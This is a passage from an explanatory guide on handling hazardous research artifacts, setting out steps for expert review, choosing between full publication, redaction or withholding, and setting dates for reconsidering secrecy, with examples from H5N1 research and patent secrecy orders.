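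4. Show the artifact to a few outside experts and to whoever can fix the problem. The influenza board had no legal power, and the journals still waited for its advice. Experts may simply disagree, though. Warren considered appointing a panel to advise him and decided that it would only add to the conflicting opinions he already had. Each additional reader could also leak the artifact.

5. Choose how much to publish: the whole artifact, a version with marked gaps, a warning, or nothing. California's rule on redaction is a reasonable model, since readers learn what kind of material is missing and why. But a marked gap also shows a skilled reader what to reconstruct. The H5N1 plan failed partly because nobody would supply the missing details to those who needed them, and a developer who tries to do so may need an export licence for recipients abroad.

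6. Set a date for reconsidering, after which the artifact becomes public unless someone justifies a further delay. Patent secrecy orders work this way on paper, since they lapse after a year unless the government renews them. In practice officials lifted only 40 in fiscal 2024, when 6,155 had been in effect at the start, so a renewal date alone does little. An automatic release date suits a software flaw that owners can patch. It would be reckless for a biological design that still has no treatment when the date arrives.
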